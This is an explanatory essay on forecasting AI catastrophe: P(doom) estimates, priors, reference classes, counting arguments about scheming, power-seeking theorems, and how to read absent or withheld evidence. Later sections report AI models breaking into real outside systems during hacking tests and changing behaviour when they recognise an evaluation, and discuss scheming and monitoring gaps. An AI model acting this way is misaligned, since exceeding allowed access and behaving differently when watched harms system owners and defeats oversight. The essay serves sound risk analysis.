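In June 2025 Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, estimated the risk of AI catastrophe by listing claims that would each rule it out if true. He gave each claim a probability and combined them into an inside-view estimate, then lowered the result with three "Bayes factors". He multiplied by 0.75 because past predictions of humanity's doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was small, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. He reported the result in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), though in a later post he remembers the figure as 3.38%.

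Both numbers are right. By 23 June, Robins had updated the original post after reading new research by Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI agents. He lowered the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%, which raised his inside-view estimate while the three factors stayed the same. He then changed the factors themselves during the debate that Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. The estimates developed as follows:

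| When | Inside view | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.6% | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 2.76% |
| 23 June 2025 | 37.5% | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 3.38% |
| Debate with Shapira, 2025 | 37.5% | × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 | About 8% |
| August 2026 | 42.2% | 60% weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.42% |

By August 2026 Robins thought that adjusting by Bayes factors had been "completely wrong". Nearly all of the final increase, from 3.38% to 17.42%, comes from the change of method rather than from new evidence. With the three original factors, an inside view of 42.2% would have given 3.8%.

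Robins multiplied probabilities by Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio and should multiply odds. Applying the same factors to the odds would have turned 37.5% into 5.1%, not 3.38%. The factors were also probably not real likelihood ratios. During the debate, Shapira pointed out that people would have seen no earlier human extinction whether or not one was about to happen, so the lack of one is barely evidence either way. Robins agreed that this wasn't proper Bayesian reasoning.

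In Robins (2026), *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he dropped the discount for past predictions and the one for unworried insiders. He now thinks that developers may stay quiet or carry on for reasons other than confidence in safety, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement calling on the US government to help pace AI progress. He kept the superforecasters, but gave them a share of the final answer instead of a factor:

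0.40 × 42.22% + 0.60 × 0.88% = 17.42%

This has the same form as the formula for doubt about an argument, with 40% trust and a fallback probability of 0.88%. The superforecasters' figure is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, so their probability of extinction would be lower, but replacing 0.88% with zero still gives 16.9%. The result depends far more on the 60% weight, which Robins calls largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9.1%. He also mentions that he could have combined the estimates logarithmically. Averaging the log odds with the same 60% weight gives about 5%. The simple average is right if 60% is the chance that his own argument is worthless and the superforecasters' estimate should be used instead. If 60% instead reflects how much he trusts one informed opinion relative to another, there is a case for the logarithmic method, and the two decimal places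 in 17.42% mean very little.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Shapira also objected that the three Bayes factors weren't independent. Superforecasters know that earlier predictions of doom failed, and this is probably one reason their estimates are low. Robins had therefore counted the failed predictions twice, once directly and once through the superforecasters. Choosing only factors that lower the estimate makes the problem worse, since a critic could add others that raise it.

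Forecasters can make the same mistake with doubts about single premises. Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment already includes the possibility that alignment will be easier than he expects, so someone who cuts his 5% for that reason counts that possibility twice. Cutting it because "power-seeking" seems a poor description of how future AI will behave would not be double counting, because none of the six credences clearly allows for that. To avoid counting doubts twice, Langosco recommends putting most of them inside the model, where a forecaster has to say which step they affect and in which direction.

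A reader can also count the same doubt twice by adjusting a forecast that the forecaster has already adjusted. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a "credence by my lights", based on someone's own view of the evidence, from a credence "all things considered", which also accounts for other people's views. Suppose a forecaster's own reasoning gives 40%, superforecasters give 1%, and the forecaster weights them equally and publishes 20.5%. A reader who takes this for the forecaster's independent view may average it with the superforecasters' 1% again and get 10.75%. This gives the superforecasters three-quarters of the weight, although the forecaster and the reader each meant to give them half. Robins's readers can avoid this because he published both the 42.22% and the 17.42%.

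## What probability should a forecaster start from?

Bayes' rule requires a prior, and a forecaster who distrusts an argument needs a fallback probability. Robins borrowed his from superforecasters, but they also had to start from some probability. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued publicly about what that starting probability should be. Both thought the future of AI was extremely uncertain, but only Cowen took this as a reason to give little weight to predictions of extinction.

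### The exchange between Cowen and Alexander

*There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) compares AI to the printing press, whose effects nobody foresaw at the start. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He expects AI to be similarly disruptive, with long-run effects that are just as unforeseeable. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity.

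Cowen also explains why thoughtful people end up expecting disaster. It is easier to destroy than to create, and destruction is easier to describe because a story in which society adapts has countless parts that nobody can specify in advance. The longer people argue about the distant future, the more pessimistic they become, and arguing gives them what he calls an "illusion of predictability".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reduced Cowen's argument to two steps, which he called the safe uncertainty fallacy: we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that uncertainty would not be reassuring. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility"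 could mean 33%, 1% or no particular number.

Cowen replied within days, in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), that this was "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI development is happening anyway, and had not considered China or Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can measure as a probability. Cowen added that people may be unable to make AI safer until they have seen more of it. According to the newsletter *AI 6 agents of change*, Alexander answered with a comparison to climate change. If China won't stop burning coal, limiting the damage becomes much harder, but that isn't a good reason to give up, and it has little bearing on how harmful warming would be.

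Cowen's position is more convincing as advice about what to do than as a forecast. In his essay, he anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of stability that Americans are used to is ending with or without AI. If he is right that nobody can stop AI, trying to stop it isn't a sensible plan even if the risk is high, and his advice doesn't depend on everything turning out fine. The size of the risk still matters for the choices that remain, such as how much to spend on alignment research, which Cowen supports and has helped to fund.

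Cowen's point about the illusion of predictability also has some force as a point about evidence. If people would produce persuasive stories of doom whether or not the danger were real, hearing one should change a forecast very little. If the chance of hearing such a story is 90% when the danger is real and 75% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, which moves a forecaster from 1% to 1.2%, or from 50% to 55%. This is a reason for forecasters to stay near their starting probability, but not a reason for that probability to be low. The fact that every specific scenario is unlikely doesn't justify a low starting probability either. If a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 1% chance and thirty of them end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 30%.

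### Equal probabilities for unknown outcomes

Alexander thinks that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% probability. His example is the question "are bloxors greeblic?", which uses made-up words so that the reader has no reason to prefer yes or no. His answer applies the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when nothing favours one over another.

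The trouble is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the outcomes:

| How the forecaster divides the future | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 1/2 |
| Extinction, permanent disempowerment with survivors, or neither | 2/3 |
| A hundred scenarios, one of which is a catastrophe | 1/100 |
| A hundred scenarios, thirty of which are catastrophes | 30/100 |

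Nothing about AI changes from one row to the next. Alexander makes fun of the 1/100 answer. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, or give us gingerbread cookies for religious reasons, and anyone who can think up another hundred stories can halve the chance that they kill us. He points out that these scenarios aren't equally specific or equally likely. But neither are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", so his objection also rules out 50% as a starting point for AI. Alexander uses 50% to show that total ignorance can't justify a very low number, and doesn't apply it to AI. He says that anyone who gives a different figure has to make a case for it.

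Choosing a more natural way to divide the outcomes doesn't always help, because there may be several natural ways. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

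- If you pick the line's two endpoints at random on the edge, the probability is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over different things. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn. Similarly, "a random future" or "a random AI" has no definite probability of being dangerous until someone specifies the process that produces it.

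### Inventions or species?

A forecaster can avoid dividing up imaginary futures by counting real cases. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a probability. If an event has happened in s of n past cases, its probability in the next case is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any cases are observed, every long-run frequency between 0% and 100% is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. With no real cases the rule gives a probability of 1/2, so it still relies on indifference, but the imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

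Alexander gave two counts that point in opposite directions. There have been about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming, and none of them wiped out humanity. There have also been about a dozen occasions on which a species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and he says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time. He rounded the two base rates to 0% and 100%. Laplace's rule gives less extreme figures:

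- Inventions: (0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) ≈ 1%
- Species: (12 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2) ≈ 93%

The first figure depends on how finely we count inventions, and a list of a thousand would give 0.1%. The second varies less, since even five species would give 86%. But the choice between the two lists matters far more than the length of either. People on LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each player can always return the other's base rate with a different one. Alexander concludes that base rates are no easier to settle than anything else about AI, and that Cowen gave no reason to prefer his.

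Both lists are also biased by the way people compile them. Only survivors can compile the list of inventions, so, as with the evidence about the collider, it could not have included one that wiped out humanity. The list is still some evidence, because survivors would have noticed inventions that killed a third of humanity. The list of species has the opposite bias. People compile it by looking back from the one species that is left, so every predecessor on it is gone, and some may have gradually evolved into their successors without anyone killing them. It also leaves out the many less intelligent species that still live alongside humans. Chimpanzees, for example, have survived but depend on what people decide to do with their forests, so a reference class that includes them is more reassuring about extinction than about disempowerment.

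Laplace's rule works only if the next case is like a random draw from the list, and whether AI fits that description depends on why the earlier cases turned out as they did. Inventions may have been safe because people controlled them, could improve them after accidents, and never had to compete with them. People can improve AI after accidents only if they survive the early ones, and they might not control it and might have to compete with it. Predecessor species may have died out because they competed for food and land with a rival they had no part in shaping, whereas people shape AI systems and can test them before release. A forecaster therefore can't choose a reference class without arguing about mechanisms, which the outside view was supposed to avoid. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject every reference class proposed for AI extinction.

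### Who has to prove what?

Some people choose a starting probability by deciding who has the burden of proof. In April 2023, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution whether anyone had published a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is high. Neither GPT-4 nor the people he asked could find one. He had looked at Carlsmith's report and two other papers, and thought none of them came close. He argued that if the chance of disaster were 99%, or even 30%, somebody should be able to model how the parts fit together.

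Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and had written one of those papers, agreed that people worried about alignment had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments formally, but he doubted that a formal model would help much. His paper was meant to show that AI seeking power against people's wishes was a credible scientific hypothesis. Anyone who accepted this should want to investigate it, whether they thought the hypothesis was 10% or 90% likely to be true.

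*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a complaint like Cowen's about Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that they neither state clear premises nor offer a theory that data could refute. This is a good reason not to change one's estimate much because of their argument, but it doesn't follow that the probability is zero until they produce a better one. Alexander gives the example of the start of the Covid pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

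A burden of proof is a rule for making decisions. A criminal court acquits a defendant whom the jury thinks 70% likely to be guilty, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. The acquittal doesn't lower the 70%. With AI, the corresponding question is how probable a catastrophe has to be before a precaution is worth taking:

probability × harm prevented > cost of the precaution

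Suppose the harm is $10 trillion and a precaution would prevent all of it. If the precaution costs $10 billion, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. If it costs $1 trillion, the probability has to be above 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support the first and oppose the second, but neither cost is a reason to change the 5% estimate.

The episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, reports him as arguing that people worried about AI need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power. The loss of freedom is a reason to require a higher probability of catastrophe before restricting AI, but it isn't evidence about how high that probability is. People who want companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them are also choosing a threshold, and they can do so without believing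 that an unproven system is probably dangerous.

### Counting possible goals

Many people who expect AI to be dangerous by default rely on a counting argument. An AI could end up with any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny share of them are compatible with human survival. Unless something steers training towards the compatible ones, the AI will probably end up with a harmful goal.

Carlsmith has discussed a version of this argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. According to the argument, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it achieve that goal later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than honest systems, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

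Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would falsely imply that networks almost always overfit, meaning they fit their training examples perfectly but fail on new ones. Counting leads to this conclusion because there are vastly more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on only 992 problems. A function chosen at random from all those that get the 992 right would have a 1 in 19,999 chance, or about 0.005%, of getting any other problem right. Yet real networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Networks that fail on new problems are also possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately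 trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and found them close to the good networks that ordinary training reaches. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit the examples.

Belrose and Pope object that going from "there are more schemers" to "a schemer is more likely" relies on the principle of indifference, which treats each possibility as about equally likely. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. He says there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that the looser version would also have led people to expect overfitting. But a forecaster who gave overfitting substantial weight before anyone had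 trained large networks might have been reasonable and still turned out to be wrong.

Several other defenders, in comments on the essay, would instead weight each possible goal by how readily training produces it, for instance by giving simple goals more weight. This weighting correctly predicts that networks generalise, because many more settings of a network correspond to a simple function than to a complicated one. It could still favour harmful goals. An AI capable enough to plan and deceive can get full marks in training whatever its ultimate goal, so good marks rule out very few goals.

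Another commenter asked what the counting adds once the weights are in place. Counting works for lottery tickets because each ticket is equally likely to win. With unequal weights, the result depends on what training favours, which experiments can investigate. In one experiment, an AI trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the AI learned to go for the coin, even though countless stranger goals would also have fitted those rounds.

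In 2026, a reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* made a similar reply, arguing that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of describing the possibilities, so the choice of description hardly matters. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs easily because they are useful. An outcome that is rare among the possibilities can still be common in practice if the process selects for it. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that selects for AI systems that leave people alive and in control.

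The addition example therefore defeats the simple counting argument, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. An honest AI and a competent schemer would both answer new addition problems correctly, so we can't tell them apart by their answers. Belrose and Pope conclude that the credence in scheming arising spontaneously should be perhaps 0.1% or less. But a forecaster who rejects a bad argument for danger returns to their fallback probability, which needn't be near 0.1%. To justify a figure that low, Belrose and Pope have to rely on their other evidence, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. This tendency counts against scheming because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape.

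### Theorems about seeking power

Some researchers have tried to make the counting mathematically rigorous. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns reward functions, the scores that an AI learns to maximise. In a simplified version, an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Of all the ways to assign four different scores to these outcomes, three-quarters give the highest score to an outcome that the AI can reach only by staying on. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the share would be 99%. In this sense "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

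Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this treats developers as if they had no influence. We want to know what AI systems will do given the rewards people choose, but the theorem describes what would happen if nobody used judgement. He doesn't deny that choosing well might be difficult, but says this needs its own argument. The theorems also tend to model AI as a simple learner with little understanding of morality, while assuming it is clever enough to overpower humanity.

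Thorstad's other main objection is that the theorems prove too weak a claim. He separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an AI achieve many different goals.
2. Many AI systems would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI with several goals might value power without being willing to take it by any means. A preference for staying switched on is even further from the third claim, the one Carlsmith's later premises depend on.

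Thorstad adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the standard examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems. One system, for example, learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

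This is good evidence that future systems will understand what people mean, but much weaker evidence about what they will want, because a schemer would give the same answer. Thorstad's 2024 paper distinguishes between understanding morality and being motivated by it, and says that we can't assume future systems will lack either; we also can't assume they will have either. His criticism shows that the theorems can't support a high probability by themselves. Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment didn't depend on a proof, so someone who accepts the criticism might lower it, but not to near zero.

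### Reasons for a starting point

The starting point would matter less if strong evidence were likely to arrive soon. The two reference classes give odds of 1 to 101 and 13 to 1, so moving a forecaster from the first to the second would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,300. The shutdown test in the first section has a ratio of 3, which would leave forecasters who started from these two classes at 2.9% and 97.5%.

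A forecaster can defend either starting point with claims about causes, but not by appealing to ignorance or counting the scenarios or goals someone can list. These claims would explain why past inventions were survivable, why some species displaced others, and which of those reasons apply to AI. Evidence about training can help too, because developers train many systems and can record how often, and under what conditions, one learns a goal they didn't intend. Those records give a base rate for a narrower question than whether humanity survives, and the forecaster still has to argue that the results will hold for systems more capable than people.

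A forecaster who finds both of Alexander's classes partly convincing can weight them by how likely each is to be the right comparison. With a 90% weight on inventions and 10% on species, the starting probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93%, or about 10%. With equal weights it is 47%. To start below 2%, the forecaster would have to be about 99% sure that AI belongs with the inventions.

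## Is missing evidence good news or bad news?

Forecasters lack much of the evidence they would like to have. Nobody has caught an AI system trying to take over a country, but no reliable test for that intention exists, and companies don't disclose everything they know. Optimists tend to read these gaps as a sign that the danger is small, and pessimists as a sign that it is hidden. Either can be right, depending on why the evidence is missing.

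### When an absent sign counts

Not seeing something is also an observation, so Bayes' rule applies to it. The absence of a warning sign should move a forecaster only as far as the sign was likelier to appear under one hypothesis than under the other:

likelihood ratio for absence = (1 − P(sign | dangerous)) ÷ (1 − P(sign | safe))

Take a forecaster who gives a 10% probability to the claim that future AI systems will be dangerous. They expect a certain warning sign with a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the sign doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The odds fall from 1 to 9 to 0.5 to 9, and the estimate falls to about 5%. The table shows how the result changes when dangerous systems are less likely to show the sign:

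| Chance of the sign if systems are dangerous | Chance if they are safe | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.3% | 11.1% |

The bottom row could describe a dangerous system that hides its intentions, compared with a safe but clumsy one that sometimes misbehaves openly. A pessimist who relies on this row has to argue that dangerous systems show the sign less often than safe ones do, not just that they sometimes hide it. If hiding cut the probability that a dangerous system shows the sign from 0.6 to 0.3, the absence of the sign would still lower the estimate, to 8.9%.

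The absence of a sign can also raise the estimate only so much. Even if dangerous systems never showed the sign, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, which would raise the forecaster's estimate from 10% to only 12.2%. If safe systems never show it, its absence can't raise the estimate at all. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, overlooked this in February 1942, when he told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous. He thought they might be saving themselves for one coordinated attack. But loyal residents would have committed no sabotage, so the lack of it was at least as likely if they were loyal as if they were plotting.

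The absence of a warning sign is usually weak evidence when the sign is rare under both hypotheses. Suppose an attempted AI coup has a 5% chance by 2030 if systems are dangerous and a 0.1% chance if they are safe. An attempt would raise a forecaster's probability that systems are dangerous from 10% to 85%, while reaching 2030 without one would lower it only to 9.6%.

### Searches that find nothing

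If nobody has run a test, its result will be missing whether AI systems are dangerous or safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the missing result shouldn't change the probability estimate. If someone has run the test and found no sign of danger, the size of the update depends on how likely the test was to detect danger if it existed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a weak search and a stronger one for cases in which its Claude models had got into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The first, an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases, which Anthropic disclosed in July. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident there. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces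 such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Those four rediscoveries allow a rough estimate of how likely the search was to catch another incident of the same kind. Laplace's rule of succession gives (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%. Someone who gave a fifth incident a 50% chance before the search should lower that to about 14% now that the search has found none. If the search had only a 30% chance of finding it, the estimate would fall only to 41%. The 83% is probably too high, because all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search would also have missed any harm that left no trace of internet access.

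Another weakness of testing a model's behaviour is that the model may notice the test. The blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In many of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this affected a choice it made. This happened more often than with earlier Claude models.

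Suppose that the earlier warning sign, with probabilities of 0.6 for dangerous systems and 0.2 for safe ones, never appears when a dangerous system recognises a test, while safe systems behave the same whether or not they recognise it. If dangerous systems recognise a third of tests, a clean result lowers the estimate from 10% to 7.7%. If they recognise two-thirds, a clean result leaves the estimate unchanged, and if they recognise more than that, it is slightly bad news. But if safe systems also never show the sign when they recognise a test, and both kinds recognise every test, a clean result is equally likely from either kind and leaves the estimate at 10%.

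Nobody outside Anthropic can put real numbers into this calculation. As cheema complains, the company published little or nothing about how much awareness of testing changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. We can't assume that this awareness always makes a model look safer. In the hacking incidents, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, and they broke into real systems.

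Deciding how much clean tests should reassure us therefore takes a separate judgement, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes explicitly. It claims that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is very unlikely, and that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Clean tests support the first claim much better if the models are bad at acting covertly. The company lists stronger covert capabilities and more widespread awareness of testing among the ways its assessment could be wrong.

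Asking people can also be a weak test. METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report and judged that a staff survey cited in the report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### When silence is suspicious

Someone who has evidence may also choose not to show it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model that explains when an audience should assume the worst. In a simple version, five AI companies run the same safety test and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each knows its score and may publish it or stay silent, but can't lie.

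If all five companies stay silent, the public assumes an average score of 3. The companies that scored 4 and 5 look better if they publish, so they do. The public now knows that the silent companies scored 3 or less and assumes an average of 2, so the company that scored 3 publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the company that scored 2 also publishes. Only the company that scored 1 gains nothing by publishing, but the public can infer its score because all the others have published.

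This chain of disclosures happens only if the public knows that every company has a score and the companies can prove their scores at no cost. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if disclosure is costly, some companies with fairly good news also keep quiet. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the same can happen if the audience isn't sure that a silent company has any information. In both cases silence is still a bad sign, but a weaker one.

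The effect of an innocent explanation can be calculated. Suppose a company's internal test gives a worrying result with a probability of 0.6 if its systems are dangerous and 0.2 if they are safe. If the company hides worrying results and publishes reassuring ones, its silence is as bad as a worrying result, and takes an outsider from 10% to 25%. Now add a 50% chance that the company would have kept quiet whatever the result, for instance to protect trade secrets. The likelihood ratio of silence becomes:

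(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.33

The outsider should go to 12.9%. If the chance of an innocent reason is 90%, they should go to only 10.4%.

This assumes that the innocent reason is equally likely to apply to good and bad results, which isn't true for some of the most important evidence about AI. A finding that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research would worry people who fear losing control of the technology, and it would also help competitors who learned how the company did it. A company that hides results only to protect its secrets will therefore hide worrying ones more often than reassuring ones, so outsiders have reason for suspicion even if they trust its motives.

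### What METR saw and the public didn't

Anthropic showed METR, the testing organisation, evidence that it didn't publish, so METR's reviews let us compare the withheld evidence with the published evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone who had assumed the missing examples were much like the published ones would have been too optimistic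 about the monitoring.

Something similar happened with estimates of how much AI had sped up research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below 2, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

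"Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the central estimate, but it would also have been true if the speed-up were 1.2. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning applies to vague statements as well as to silence. A company that could have said "less than 1.5" would have had reason to, because that sounds safer. A sceptical reader would have guessed a figure close to 2, and in this case would have been right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

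METR also made its own estimate, with extensive access to private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such a reason is innocent, but it applies more often to worrying findings than to reassuring ones. Publishing everything still wouldn't have settled the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

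The August report also came with a review that Anthropic had Claude write. One of its criticisms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that the company had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Readers know only that the incident was informative, so they can't tell whether it would have raised or lowered their estimate. They can only consider whether Anthropic would have been as willing to redact a reassuring one.

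An independent reviewer can remove much of the suspicion. In the earlier example, a company's silence raised an outsider's estimate from 10% to 25%. A reviewer then examines the hidden evidence and reports that the risk is low. If the reviewer would say this 90% of the time when the systems are safe and 20% of the time when they are dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 0.22 and the outsider's estimate falls to 6.9%, below the original 10%.

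These numbers depend on the reviewer's competence and freedom to speak. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. Their review also criticizes the report, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't allowing only praise. For the November assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

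Cotra (2026), who works at METR, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that outside scientists should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on hard scientific questions. If they can see the evidence, they can reach their own conclusions and find out which evaluators are any good. The 90% and 20% in the calculation above describe how reliable the reviewer is, and outsiders can't estimate those figures from verdicts alone. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible.

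### Arguments that nobody makes

Evidence can be missing because nobody had a reason to produce it. Sempere suspects that this has happened to the arguments against AI risk. A small group of intelligent people has spent years developing the case for concern, and no group has put the same effort into the case against. Someone who hears about the danger and thinks the chance is one in a million will usually work on something else instead of developing their objection.

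A member of Sempere's forecasting team, Samotsvety, compared this with Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time critics of them, so the apologists have an answer to every common objection, and a fair-minded newcomer may conclude that they have the better arguments. Winning most of the debates is therefore weak evidence that a side is right. Having prepared answers doesn't make a side wrong, though, since biologists are right about evolution and also have an answer to every common creationist objection.

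The lack of a rebuttal is stronger evidence the harder people have looked for one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the case for high risk has a serious flaw. If people had a 30% chance of finding such a flaw by now, their failure to find one lowers the probability that it exists only to 41%. If they had a 90% chance, the probability falls to 9%. The search has become more thorough since Sempere wrote in early 2023. Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems and Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting arguments are the kind of sustained work that Sempere thought was missing. Both weakened particular arguments without showing that the risk is negligible.

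Sempere is also suspicious of how people become convinced. Those who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often become more worried. They may be learning from better-informed people, but leaving their usual surroundings also makes people more open to beliefs of all sorts, true or false. To an outsider, their change of mind is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

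Katja Grace of AI Impacts suspects that many arguments about AI also leave out how strong each force is. Grace guesses that people treat any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited. If a regulation can't stop every dangerous project, they call it worthless, and if nobody can delay AI forever, they assume that no useful delay is possible. Grace calls this a weak guess and possibly unfair, but forecasters can address the gap by estimating how strong each force is. Companies' incentive to build dangerous systems supports a much higher probability of catastrophe if it is worth a trillion dollars than if a modest fine would cancel it.

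### The catastrophes that haven't happened

Humanity has survived every danger so far, and people disagree about how reassuring that is. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that it is less reassuring than it looks. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to the existence of observers", not the company.) Their argument, like Tegmark and Bostrom's point about the collider, starts from the fact that only survivors can examine the past.

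Let P be the probability that a certain kind of catastrophe happens in some past period, and Q the probability that there are still people around afterwards if it does. The probability that it happened, given that people are here to ask, is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

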